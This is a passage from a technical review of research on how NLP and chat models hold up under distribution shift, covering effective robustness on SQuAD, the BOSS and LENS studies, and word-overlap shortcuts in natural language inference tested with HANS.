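| Full fine-tuning with a new output layer | All parameters | Defines the trend |
| The same, with few examples | All parameters | About on it |
| Prompt fine-tuning with few examples | All parameters, but no new layer; the model writes the answer as text | Above |
| Adapters, prefix tuning and LoRA | A small set of parameters | Like full fine-tuning of the same kind |
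| RXF and FreeLB | All parameters, with altered inputs during training | About on it |
| In-context learning | Nothing; the prompt contains one or four solved examples | Well above |
| Zero-shot use | Nothing; the prompt contains only the passage and question | Well above |

Nearly all the models scored lower on the other data sets than on SQuAD, and the models with the best SQuAD scores had some of the largest drops.

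Architecture made no clear difference. Awadalla and colleagues compared encoder-only models such as BERT, which process a passage as a whole, with decoder-only models such as GPT-2, which predict text piece by piece, and with models that combine the two designs. All three types were equally robust when they had the same kind of output layer, though the comparison is imperfect because the models had been trained on different collections of text. The number of parameters was also not strongly related to effective robustness within the BERT and GPT-2 families, where the models' earlier training was more alike.

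Models trained with parameter-efficient methods were neither more nor less robust than fully fine-tuned models. These methods had seemed promising because they leave most of what the model learned earlier unchanged.

RXF and FreeLB were designed to make models more robust. FreeLB, a form of adversarial training, shifts the numbers that represent each word in a direction that raises the loss, then trains the model on the result. The variant of RXF in this experiment adds random noise to those numbers and penalises the model if its output changes. Models trained with either method stayed on the trend. Awadalla and colleagues applied both methods only to encoder-only models and did not test them on large decoder-only models.

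The methods that departed from the trend trained the model little or not at all on SQuAD. The best fully fine-tuned model and the best in-context model had similar average scores on the other 15 datasets, although the fine-tuned model scored more than 10 points higher on SQuAD. The fine-tuned model corresponds to model B in the example above, and the in-context model to model A.

Awadalla and colleagues fine-tuned GPT models on 16 SQuAD examples, then 32, and so on up to 1,024, repeating each run three times with different random examples. With more examples, the SQuAD score rose and the advantage in effective robustness shrank. The two models that stood out most in this few-example group, GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo, were also its only models with more than a billion parameters, so size may matter there after all. The evidence is less clear for prompt fine-tuning on all of SQuAD, which Awadalla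 and colleagues describe as more robust than the baseline in one place but leave out of their list of exceptions to the trend.

Random differences between training runs are unlikely to explain much of this. Six copies of the RoBERTa Large model, fine-tuned with different random starting points and data orders, had nearly the same average effective robustness.

Some of the individual data sets departed from the average pattern:

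- On the new Wikipedia questions, every model scored about as well as on SQuAD, which left little room for any method to help.
- On DROP, which often requires counting or arithmetic, fine-tuned models improved slowly until they reached about 70 F1 on SQuAD and quickly after that.
- On SearchQA, which pairs quiz questions with search results, most zero-shot and in-context models lost their advantage. Only the large GPT-J and OPT-175B kept it.

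The SearchQA result may be partly due to shortened passages. For in-context learning, Awadalla and colleagues cut each test passage to 200 tokens (words or pieces of words), which can easily remove the answer from a long page of search results. They do not mention such a cut for zero-shot use, so it is probably not the whole explanation.

### How both scores can rise while robustness falls

A model's effective robustness can fall even when both of its scores rise. For example, if model A, which scored 75% on ImageNet and 69% on ImageNetV2, trains further and reaches 85% and 75%, its ImageNetV2 score rises by 6 points. But the baseline for its ImageNet score rises by 12.4 points, from 62.8% to 75.2%, so its effective robustness falls from 6.2 points to −0.2.

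Andreassen and colleagues observed this in image models. They took networks pretrained on a large collection of images, fine-tuned them on ImageNet or the smaller CIFAR-10, and measured both accuracies after every pass through the data. Effective robustness rose, peaked partway through fine-tuning, and then declined. By the end, none was left on ImageNetV2, but some remained on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. Networks trained from random parameters had no significant effective robustness at any stage.

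Larger and more varied pretraining datasets raised the peak, as did larger networks and harder examples during fine-tuning.

At the peak, the networks also made different mistakes from ordinary ones. Ordinary models tend to misclassify the same images, and earlier theoretical work had linked this overlap to the straight-line relationship between the two accuracies. About 4.8% of ImageNet test images were misclassified by every ordinary model in the comparison. A network at its peak classified 237 of these images (10%) correctly. Andreassen and colleagues inspected the 237 images by hand and found no pattern.

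Forgetting the old task, at least as measured by accuracy on it, is not enough to explain the loss of effective robustness. Andreassen and colleagues tested this explanation by mixing old images into the new training data. When a network moved from ImageNet to CIFAR-10, its ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to 39% without the old images, but only to 63% with them. Yet the old images did not help it keep more of its effective robustness. Reusing the original category labels didn't help either, and neither did changing the order of easy and hard examples.

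Andreassen and colleagues also note that the models with the highest accuracy on shifted data had no effective robustness. Stopping training when effective robustness peaks would preserve it for researchers to study, but would leave users with a less accurate model.

### What pretraining adds

Awadalla and colleagues tested only pretrained models, which had first learned from a large body of general text, so their experiment could not show whether pretraining itself helps. Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues had compared pretrained models such as BERT with older designs on seven data sets in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (2020). They trained each model on one part of a data set and tested it on another part, or trained it on one of two similar data sets and tested it on the other.

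The pretrained models' scores usually fell less when the test text came from a different source than the training text. In a task that involved judging how similar two sentences are, an older recurrent network's score fell by more than 35% when the test moved from one source of image captions to another, while RoBERTa's rose slightly. A BERT model trained to judge inferences between sentences from telephone conversations scored 81.4% on telephone conversations, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversations.

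Hendrycks and colleagues measured the raw gap between the two scores. This measure tends to make accurate models look more robust than they are, as the comparison of BERT with BiDAF on Amazon reviews showed.

This objection does not apply to all their results. Classifiers trained on IMDb film reviews had similar accuracy on other IMDb reviews, whatever their design, but their accuracy on shorter reviews by professional critics varied considerably, and the pretrained models did best. When reference scores are nearly equal, a smaller gap is evidence of effective robustness.

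Their other findings mostly agree with the later experiment. Larger BERT and ALBERT models did not have smaller gaps. A compressed version of BERT had a larger gap, so compression may do harm that an ordinary test would not reveal. RoBERTa did better than BERT Large, and one of the main differences between them is that RoBERTa was trained on more text. But the amount of text alone cannot explain why pretraining helps, because some of the older models used word representations learned from about 840 billion tokens, compared with roughly 3 billion for BERT.

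### Five tasks with different patterns

The straight line that defines effective robustness is an empirical finding and might not hold for every task. *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark called BOSS to examine a wider range of tasks. It covers five, each with one reference data set and three others.

Yuan and colleagues argued that earlier tests had often used shifts that were too mild. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, had paired reviews from IMDb with reviews from the critics' collection, and the two sets scored 84.6 out of 100 on an automatic measure of similarity. A model trained on Amazon reviews got 92.7% of the IMDb reviews and 90.9% of the critics' reviews right. For BOSS, Yuan and colleagues therefore looked for data sets that differed from the reference in source and meaning, and gave priority to those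 on which a trained model did worst. This makes the benchmark demanding, but its average drop in performance overstates the effect of a typical change of source.

They then varied the model size, the number of training steps, the amount of training data and the number of trainable parameters, and plotted the two scores against each other.

| Task | Reference set | Score on the other sets as the reference score rises |
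|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (is a review favourable?) | Amazon reviews | Rises along a straight line |
| Finding names in text | Few-NERD, from Wikipedia | Rises along a straight line |
| Detecting toxic comments | Civil Comments | Mostly rises along a straight line, but falls on AdvCivil |
| Question answering | SQuAD | Rises slowly, then quickly |
| Inference between sentences | MNLI | Mostly falls at first, then rises |

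Yuan and colleagues suggest that models learn shortcuts first and the task itself later. In question answering, the shortcuts would help little on other data sets, so performance there would improve slowly until the model learned something more general. In inference between sentences, a shortcut such as counting shared words could hurt performance on other data sets until the model stopped relying on it.

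The bend in the question-answering results may simply come from the scale of the plot. Yuan and colleagues plotted percentages, and a line that is straight on the logit scale curves on a percentage scale. Their fully trained model scored 93.1 on SQuAD and 51.2 on AdversarialQA, a set of questions people wrote to defeat a model. A logit line with a slope of 1 through that point gives an AdversarialQA score of about 10 when the SQuAD score is 60, and about 24 when it is 80. The AdversarialQA score would therefore rise about 13 points as the SQuAD score went from 60 to 80, and another 28 as it went from 80 to 93. That would look like a turning point even if nothing had changed in how the model learned.

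Such rescaling cannot turn a rising line into a falling one, so the patterns for inference and AdvCivil need another explanation. In the inference example that Yuan and colleagues show, models scored roughly between 28% and 38% on the shifted set, close to the third that random guessing would get with three possible labels. These models had barely learned to handle the shifted set. Yuan and colleagues made AdvCivil by running automatic attacks on comments from the reference set, so it is not a natural shift. Better models did worse on it, which fits the idea that they relied on cues that the attacks removed.

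BOSS also tested FreeLB. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, it raised the score on 9 of the 15 shifted sets and lowered it on 6, for an average gain of 0.9 points. The largest gain, 6.1 points, was on AdvCivil. In question answering, FreeLB raised the SQuAD score from 93.1 to 93.5 and the average of the three shifted scores by 1.1 points. This does not show a gain in robustness, because with a logit slope of 1 the small improvement on SQuAD would by itself predict a gain of about 1.4 points on the shifted sets. Awadalla and colleagues found much the same. None of the other four methods that Yuan and colleagues tried did better overall, and combining several models made nearly everything worse.

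Larger language models with solved examples in the prompt did better than small fine-tuned models on most of the shifted sets but worse on the reference sets. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 87.8% on Amazon reviews against 90.9% for the fine-tuned model, but 77.2% against 47.4% on DynaSent, which includes many sentences written to mislead a classifier. Exceptions included questions about CNN articles, on which the fine-tuned model scored 63.8 against 50.4.

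### The reference when a model has seen everything

The fine-tuned model in that comparison had certainly trained on Amazon reviews, and GPT-3.5 Turbo may have trained on some of the test sets too. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the only confirmed distribution shift for such models is over time, which requires test data published after the training data were collected. Other researchers assume that their out-of-distribution sets are new to the models, as *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) does.

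The choice of reference set can change which models appear more robust. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared image models trained on ImageNet with others trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. The YFCC models appeared more robust on ImageNetV2 when ImageNet was the reference, but the ImageNet models appeared more robust when the reference was YFCC. A model tends to score lower on a reference set that does not match its training data, so the trend predicts a lower score on the shifted data, which is easier to exceed.

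Their remedy is to use both references at once. If x and y are a model's accuracies on the two, the baseline becomes

β(x, y) = logit⁻¹(w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b)

which is a plane instead of a line. In a similar comparison on small photographs, the average effective robustness of ImageNet models fell from 3.9 points with one reference to 0.6 with two. The advantage of CLIP, a well-known family of models that learn from captioned images, also shrank. The method needs a test set that matches each source of training data and many models to fit the plane, so Shi and colleagues handled only two sources at a time.

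The same problem affects the question-answering results. Zero-shot models were not trained specifically on SQuAD, while the fine-tuned ones had a great deal of training on it, so part of the zero-shot advantage could come from using SQuAD as the only reference. The decline from 16 to 1,024 examples could have the same cause, because each added example also makes SQuAD a better match for the model's training. Direct comparisons of shifted scores don't depend on a reference, so this objection does not apply to GPT-3.5 Turbo's 30-point lead on DynaSent, although that lead may be due in large part to the model's size and training data.

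Work on CLIP shows how much a model's training data can matter. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) reports that randomly removing training examples changes a model's accuracy but not its effective robustness, so the number of examples alone is not the cause. In *Interpreting CLIP* (2023), CLIP models were robust after training on broad collections of web images, but not after training on ImageNet pictures with captions. Sketches are not a new distribution for a model that has trained on many of them. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) shows that changing which images CLIP trained on changed its effective robustness on sketches and other renditions, but hardly at all on ordinary photographs, which the filter had left in the training data.

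A more recent approach compares a model only with itself. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models from the OPT and OLMo2 families on sentence inference and tested them repeatedly during training, on the reference set and on seven others. For each of the seven, they fitted a curve that predicts the score from the reference score at the same point in training. Subtracting the predicted score from the actual score gives effective robustness relative to the model's own training history. Differences in pretraining cannot distort this measure because the pretrained model is the same throughout.

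They then checked whether a model that did better than predicted on one set also did so on another. Sometimes it did, and sometimes the relation was negative. For the same two sets, the relation could be positive in one model and negative in another, with no clear effect of size. A 30-billion-parameter OPT model fine-tuned on 128 examples scored 86.0% on one of the other sets and 49.7% on another, where guessing would get 50%. An average over 15 data sets, like the one Awadalla and colleagues mostly relied on, can hide such differences.

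Even with this approach, the pretrained model may already have seen the test sets. OLMo2's training data are public, but Boglioni and colleagues found them too large to search easily. Their indirect checks were mostly inconclusive, though they found no sign that the models had memorised the test sets outright.

When people use a model in conversation, more can change than the text it receives. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, warns that a model can look robust because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data and still fail when users' goals or the form of the interaction change. It also counts the scoring rule as part of the distribution, and compares testing such a model to monitoring a system that keeps changing, partly in response to the model's own behaviour.

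## How prompts from real users shift and what that does to chat models

The SQuAD experiments changed the source of the text but kept the task the same. Users of a chat model change both, and a model trained on last year's prompts will have to answer next year's. Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied this kind of natural shift with real prompts in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, using a method they call LENS.

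Their prompts come from *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a collection of about a million conversations from roughly 205,000 IP addresses. Between April 2023 and May 2024, Zhao and colleagues offered free use of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to anyone who agreed to have their chats published.

These users were not typical. The service ran on Hugging Face, a site for sharing machine-learning models, so many of them probably worked in computing. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compares a later release of WildChat with conversations from about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Even among occasional users, programming made up 14.5% of WildChat conversations and 5.1% of Copilot ones, while creative writing made up 21.6% and 3.5%.

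### 192 settings from one collection

Seegmiller and Preum kept 479,000 different English prompts, each the first message of a conversation, together with the OpenAI model's reply. They split them in three ways:

- By time. They sorted the prompts by date and cut them into 12 equal parts, which they call months. A model learns from prompts up to one month and then meets prompts from a later one. This gives 64 settings.
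- By user group. They treated each address as one person and sorted people by when they first appeared and by how many prompts they sent per day. Eight of the nine resulting groups had enough data. Pairing each group with every other, in both directions, gives 56 settings.
- By place. Nine places had enough data: five American states, Paris, Moscow, Krasnodar Krai in southern Russia, and Tokyo. Pairing them in the same way gives 72 settings.

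### Measuring how far apart two sets of prompts are

Studies of robustness often assume that two data sets differ without measuring by how much. Seegmiller and Preum measured it, mainly with MAUVE, which Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) introduced in *MAUVE* to check how closely machine-written text resembles human text. It works as follows:

1. Take 1,000 prompts from each set and turn each prompt into a list of numbers that reflects its content. Seegmiller and Preum used the chat model's own internal activations for this.
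2. Pool the prompts and sort them into clusters of similar ones.
3. Count what share of each set falls into each cluster. This gives two histograms, P and Q.
4. Blend the histograms into R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, where λ is between 0 and 1, and measure how far P and Q each lie from the blend. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P|R) = Σⱼ P(j) ln(P(j)/R(j)), which is zero when the two histograms match.
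5. Convert each divergence into a number between 0 and 1 with exp(−c · KL). Pillutla and colleagues recommend c = 5. The two numbers are the coordinates of a point, and varying λ traces a curve. MAUVE is the area under that curve.

The blend is necessary because the direct divergence between P and Q is infinite whenever one set has a cluster that the other lacks.

Suppose there are only two clusters, coding and stories. One set is half coding and half stories, and the other is 90% coding. An even blend of the two sets is 70% coding. Their divergences from the blend are 0.087 and 0.116, which give the point (0.56, 0.65) on the curve. The score is the area under the whole curve, about 0.67 here. Identical histograms score 1, and two sets with no cluster in common score about 0.004.

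The exact MAUVE score depends on the number of clusters and prompts, and small samples raise it. *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022) therefore recommends comparing scores rather than interpreting one on its own. As a baseline, Seegmiller and Preum drew 72 pairs of sets at random from all the English prompts, and these averaged 0.96. Sets from different user groups averaged 0.61, sets from different times 0.54, and sets from different places 0.05. A count of shared word sequences put the three kinds of split in the same order.

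Hicke and Tomlinson found that requests to write a text grew from 23% of WildChat conversations to 55% between spring 2023 and late summer 2024, while simple factual questions fell from 32% to 17%. In the Copilot data, most such changes came from new users with different habits, and people who stayed changed little. Shifts over time may therefore be largely due to changes in who is using the model.

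The score for places is so low that geography is probably not the main cause. California and Tokyo scored 0.54, but the average over all 72 settings was 0.05. Pairs of American states must therefore average less than 0.2, so they differ more from one another than California does from Tokyo. Seegmiller and Preum point to differences in culture and language, but a few very active people in each place could have the same effect. The paper's sample prompts from Pennsylvania include two requests for scripts about American college sports, and those from Massachusetts include two for a "vividly detailed story", which look like the habits of individuals. In the later release of WildChat, Hicke and Tomlinson found that 3,099 addresses were unusually busy or probably shared, and that these produced about a fifth of all conversations.

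### Head-to-head comparisons with an oracle

Seegmiller and Preum could not compute accuracy because prompts such as a request for a story have no single correct answer, so they compared two models in each setting. The source model was trained on one set of prompts and replies, such as those from Paris. The oracle model was trained on data from the target setting, such as Tokyo, but not on the test prompts. Its replies can still be poor, since "oracle" refers only to where its training data came from.

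Both models started from the same base model and learned from the same number of examples, either 5,000 or 10,000. Each then answered the same 100 prompts from the target setting. OpenAI's GPT-4o chose the better reply in each pair or declared a tie. Seegmiller and Preum did this with three base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama3-8B). With 27 source data sets, that made 81 trained models and 57,600 test prompts.

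| Split | MAUVE | Source model lost | Source model won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

(The rows add up to slightly less than 100%, and Seegmiller and Preum do not explain the remainder. Their summary gives the loss rate between user groups as 88%.)

Seegmiller and Preum report an average loss of 73%, which is the average of the three loss rates. It means that GPT-4o preferred the oracle's reply in 73% of comparisons, not that accuracy fell by 73%. The loss rate doesn't measure how much better the preferred replies were. If the oracle's replies were always slightly better, the loss rate would be 100%, even though users might hardly notice the difference. If the two models tied on 95 of 100 prompts and the source model failed badly on the other five, the loss rate would be only 5%.

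Two equally good models would each lose half of the comparisons that don't end in a tie, so when there are ties, parity means a loss rate below 50%. In one example from the study, a Qwen2.5-7B model trained on months 0 to 3 was tested on prompts from month 7. It lost 53% of the comparisons, tied 15% and won about 30%. An equally good model would have lost about 41%, so the shift accounts for roughly 12 points of the loss rate.

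By the same calculation, parity is about 41% for the splits by time, where the source models lost 44%. Older training data therefore put them at only a small disadvantage on average, though the disadvantage grew with the number of months between training and test. For user groups and places, parity is about 45%, and the source models lost nearly twice that. These parity figures assume that the judge was fair. Comparing two models trained on different random samples from the same setting would have tested this, but Seegmiller and Preum report no such comparison.

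### Two reference points for a drop

Most of the experiments described so far compare a model's score on new data with its score on familiar data. LENS compares it with another model's performance on the same new data. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, showed that the choice can change the verdict. They define two drops:

source drop = (source model on source data) − (source model on target data)

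target drop = (target-trained model on target data) − (source model on target data)

Suppose a model trained on students' questions gets 88% of such questions right. Lawyers and programmers then ask it their own questions, for which separately trained models are also available.

| New questions from | Student-trained model | Model trained on that group | Source drop | Target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
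| Lawyers | 74% | 76% | 14 points | 2 points |
| Programmers | 84% | 93% | 4 points | 9 points |

The student-trained model seems to handle programmers' questions better than lawyers' when judged by the source drop, but worse when judged by the target drop. Lawyers' questions are hard even for a model trained on them, which scores 76, only 2 points more than the student-trained model. Programmers' questions are easy for a model trained on them, which scores 93, and the student-trained model scores well below that. The source drop minus the target drop equals the gap between the two models' scores on their own data, which is 88 − 76 = 12 points for lawyers and 88 − 93 = −5 points for programmers.

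Calderon and colleagues measured both drops for more than 14,000 shifts, using 21 models and seven tasks. When they fine-tuned models to judge inferences between sentences, this gap accounted for 83% of the variation in the source drop but only 6% of the variation in the target drop. A large source drop on that task therefore mostly meant that the new data were harder. The pattern was weaker in sentiment analysis, at 34% and 8%. Calderon and colleagues recommend reporting both drops, or the target drop if only one is possible. However, measuring the target drop requires training data from the new setting, which a developer may not have.

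The LENS loss rate is the same kind of measure as the target drop, except that it counts preferences instead of points. It indicates whether training on the new users' prompts would have produced better replies, but it doesn't compare the replies with those the old users received. Although Seegmiller and Preum describe degraded performance, a model with an 88% loss rate might therefore serve its new users as well as it served its old ones.

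### Why the losses are so lopsided

Both models in the comparison have the same pretraining, the same amount of further training and the same test prompts, so harder prompts cannot explain why one of them loses.

Better training data in some groups cannot explain most of the losses either. WildChat's replies came from both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so a group that used GPT-4 more would have better training examples. But each pair of groups was tested in both directions. If one group's model were better overall, it would win on both groups' prompts, and the average loss rate would be near 50%. Instead, source models lost about 87% of comparisons, with a standard deviation of only 4 points between settings, so each model must have had a strong advantage on prompts from its own group.

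Part of that advantage may come from near-copies. Seegmiller and Preum removed repeated prompts and kept the test prompts out of the oracle's training data, but this does not catch a template that somebody reuses with new details. They noticed such templates among heavy users, including one that asks for a very short reply to a message. Because they split the data by prompt and not by person, an oracle could have been trained on a template that the same person used again in the test. Training the oracle without any prompts from the people in the test would show how much of the advantage remains.

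MAUVE does not explain why the loss rate was twice as high across user groups as across time periods, since the user groups were slightly closer together. The design of the time splits probably accounts for some of the difference. The oracle for month 7 was trained on a random sample of months 0 to 7, so only about an eighth of its examples came from month 7, and about half came from months the source model was trained on. The training data for these two models therefore had much more in common than the training data for the Paris and Tokyo models.

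In the time splits, some of the oracle's small lead may come from having better replies to imitate. The oracle always has the more recent data, and from January 2024, more WildChat conversations used GPT-4 than GPT-3.5. The argument from paired groups does not apply here because the time splits only go from earlier to later data.

GPT-4o was the only judge. Language-model judges can favour whichever reply comes first, and Seegmiller and Preum told GPT-4o to avoid this but do not say whether they swapped the order of the replies. If they used the same order throughout, the near-even results for the time splits suggest that this bias was too small to produce loss rates of 88%.

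### Whether a widely trained model would lose as often

No company would normally train a general chat model on 10,000 prompts from one group of users. Doing so fits the model closely to that group, much as more training on SQuAD reduced effective robustness. Seegmiller and Preum acknowledge that they did not study the effect of deliberately mixing data from different groups.

In the time splits, the source models were trained on data from everyone who had used the service up to a certain date, and they lost only slightly more often than they won. This suggests that varied training data removes much of the disadvantage, although the overlap with the oracle's data inflates the result.

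Calderon and colleagues also tested GPT-4, giving it four solved examples in the prompt and no further training. One task was to identify which features of a product or service a review mentions and whether it praises them. GPT-4's average score fell from 51.0 to 47.9 when the examples came from a different kind of review than the test. The best fine-tuned model fell from 74.4 to 47.2 when its training data came from a different kind of review. GPT-4 lost much less, but it had started much lower, and the two models ended up with nearly the same score.

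Model size alone made no visible difference in LENS. Under shifts between user groups, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 89% of its comparisons and the 7-billion-parameter one lost 88%. But both were trained on the same narrow subsets of data, so this is weak evidence about a frontier model trained on data from all these groups.

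## Models of textual inference with equal test accuracy and unequal robustness

The models in the LENS experiment learned from different prompts, so their different behavior is unsurprising. Models trained on the same examples can also differ greatly in robustness, even when their clean accuracies are almost identical. Some of the clearest evidence comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis). For example, "Finally she turned back to him" implies "She turned to him", so the correct label is entailment. The other labels are contradiction, when the premise rules out the hypothesis, and neutral, when the premise neither implies the hypothesis nor rules it out.

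Most of the experiments below use MNLI, which has about 393,000 training pairs. The premises come from several kinds of text, and crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses.

### The word-overlap shortcut

One shortcut for this task is to answer "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. It gives the right answer for the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". If the premise is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge", the shortcut still gives "entailment", which is now wrong.

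McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, found 2,158 pairs in MNLI's training set that support this shortcut and 261 that contradict it. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could keep the shortcut and handle those pairs with a second one about negation.

To find out whether models rely on word overlap, McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS. It contains 30,000 pairs generated from 30 templates, and the shortcut gives the wrong answer on half of them. The pairs test three versions of the shortcut:

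- The hypothesis reuses words from the premise in a different arrangement, as in the example of the judge and the actor.
- The hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise, such as "The actor danced" from "The doctor near the actor danced".
- The hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise, such as "The artist slept" from "If the artist slept, the actor ran".

HANS treats neutral and contradiction as a single label, "not entailed", so random guessing scores 50%.

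Four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, were nearly always right on the pairs that fit the shortcut but mostly scored below 10% on the pairs that contradict it. BERT, which scored 84% on MNLI, got 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". Other research had found that BERT can tell subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues therefore think BERT failed mainly because training on MNLI did little to make it use this distinction for inference.

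HANS is also harder for people than MNLI. Crowdworkers averaged 76% on HANS, compared with 92% on MNLI in another study. Three linguists averaged 97% on HANS. But the crowdworkers did about equally well on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed pairs (77%), so the difficulty of the sentences alone cannot explain why the models' errors were so one-sided.

### One hundred runs of the same model

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT on MNLI 100 times. The runs started from the same pretrained model and used the same examples, differing only in the order of the examples and the random initial values of the small output layer.

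| Test | Lowest run | Mean | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI development set | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| HANS, rearranged words, not entailed | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| Of these, subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Of these, extra prepositional phrase | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Of these, passive sentences | 0% | 1% | 4% |
| HANS, unbroken stretch, not entailed | 1% | 5% | 14% |
| HANS, grammatical unit, not entailed | 3% | 13% | 24% |

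Depending on the run, a researcher who trained BERT once could have concluded that it never detects a swapped subject and object, or that it usually does. Other results hardly varied, and every run did well on the entailed pairs and failed on the passive sentences.

The six copies of RoBERTa Large that Awadalla and colleagues compared differed much less, but their scores were averages over 15 data sets, whereas HANS tests grammatical constructions individually.

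The runs also labeled individual MNLI pairs much the same way, with any two runs agreeing on 93.1% of the labels on average. All 100 were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 development pairs, and all were wrong on 526. Looking at individual MNLI answers would therefore have revealed little about how the runs would do on HANS.

Later work suggests that the runs had reached different solutions. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues found that the runs that used grammar and those that mostly ignored word order lie in separate basins of the loss. A basin is a region of parameter settings with low loss, and moving from one basin to another means passing through settings that perform worse on the training task.

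### Why clean accuracy cannot separate them

Suppose one model uses word overlap and another uses grammar, and a test set contains only pairs on which the two features agree.

| All words of the hypothesis are in the premise | The grammar supports the hypothesis | Right label | Share of standard test | Share of challenge test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Entailed | 50% | 50% |
| No | No | Not entailed | 50% | 0% |
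| Yes | No | Not entailed | 0% | 50% |

The overlap model scores 100% on the standard test and 50% on the challenge test, while the grammar model scores 100% on both. A larger standard test with the same mix of pairs would not distinguish them.

In real data the two features sometimes disagree, but those cases can change the clean score by no more than their share of the test set. The 261 pairs that contradict the overlap shortcut make up less than 0.07% of MNLI's training set. If the development set has the same share, it contains six or seven such pairs, and getting all of them right instead of none would raise accuracy by about 0.07 points. The 100 runs differed in accuracy by up to 1.2 points for other reasons. Training has the same limitation, because failing on so few examples barely increases a model's loss.

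Choosing the run with the best clean score is therefore unlikely to help, and may not even produce a model that does better on clean data. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023), researchers trained a BERT model 1,000 times to recognise paraphrases. The 15% of runs with the best validation scores were only 0.09 points above average on the test set.

### Adding challenge examples to the training data

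If the training data rarely contradict a shortcut, researchers can add examples that do. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new pairs built like those in HANS to MNLI's training set, increasing its size by about 8%. BERT then did very well on HANS, and its MNLI test accuracy rose from 84.1% to 84.4%.

The new pairs used the same templates as the test, so the model might have memorised the templates. When McCoy and colleagues left some templates out of the training data, the results were mixed. BERT did well on the withheld sentences that began with adverbs such as "certainly" or "probably". But it scored 0% on entailed passive sentences when it had seen only non-entailed ones in the added data, probably because it had replaced its old shortcut with a new one, that a passive premise means "not entailed". The added examples also helped on another group's test, which used comparisons such as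 "the cat is not more nasty than the dog". They helped a great deal on short sentences and modestly on long ones.

In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) fine-tuned models on a few challenge examples to diagnose why the models fail. They reason that if this closes the gap between the original and challenge scores without lowering the original score, the original training data lacked such cases. If more training changes neither score, the model may be unable to handle them. If the original score falls, the two data sets may conflict. They applied this method to two inference models older than BERT (ESIM and DA) and to two reading-comprehension models.

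| Challenge | What it changes | Challenge score after training | Original score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | Adds "and true is true" to the hypothesis | Gap nearly closed | Stayed high |
| Negation | Adds "and false is not true" to the hypothesis | Gap nearly closed | Stayed high |
| Spelling | Misspells words | Little improvement | Unchanged |
| Length | Adds "and true is true" five times to the premise | Little improvement | Unchanged |
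| Numbers | Uses new pairs about quantities | Gap closed | Fell substantially |
| Jia and Liang's attack on SQuAD | Adds a misleading sentence to the passage | About 60% of the gap closed | Fell |

ESIM needed only 100 examples to close over 90% of the gap on word overlap and negation. But closing the gap does not mean that the model has learned the skill the test is named after. Three simple rules score above 80% on the numbers test. For instance, 35% of its hypotheses contain "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those are neutral. On the word-overlap test, a model only has to learn to ignore one fixed phrase. That phrase also lowers the proportion of words the two sentences share, whereas HANS uses pairs that share nearly all their words. Success on one test is therefore weak evidence about performance on the other.

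### Editing examples to change the right answer

Counterfactual augmentation is meant to teach a model which features matter. People edit an existing example just enough to make a different label correct. In one example, the premise describes a lady next to her two children, who are eating a pizza, and the hypothesis is "The two children near the lady are eating something." Replacing "eating" with "drinking" in the hypothesis changes the label from entailment to contradiction. Because the two versions are otherwise identical, a model trained on both should learn to rely on the changed word rather than on incidental features.

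Kaushik and colleagues had crowdworkers edit pairs from SNLI, an older inference data set based on image captions. The workers changed either the premise or the hypothesis to fit each of the two other labels. People then filtered the results, leaving 9,064 edited pairs from 2,266 originals, according to *PairCFR* (2024).

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained RoBERTa on about 8,300 of these original and edited pairs. For comparison, they trained it on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs and on the 1,700 originals alone. They then tested it on data from elsewhere:

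- On MNLI, the edited data did better than the originals alone but no better than the same number of ordinary pairs.
- On the negation test, the edited data did worse than either alternative.
- On HANS, scores were consistently below 3%, presumably on the non-entailed pairs, since always answering "entailment" scores 50% on the full set.

The edited data contained fewer distinct four-word sequences than the ordinary data (42,500 versus 60,200). Examples made by small edits repeat most of the original text, so each one adds less variety.

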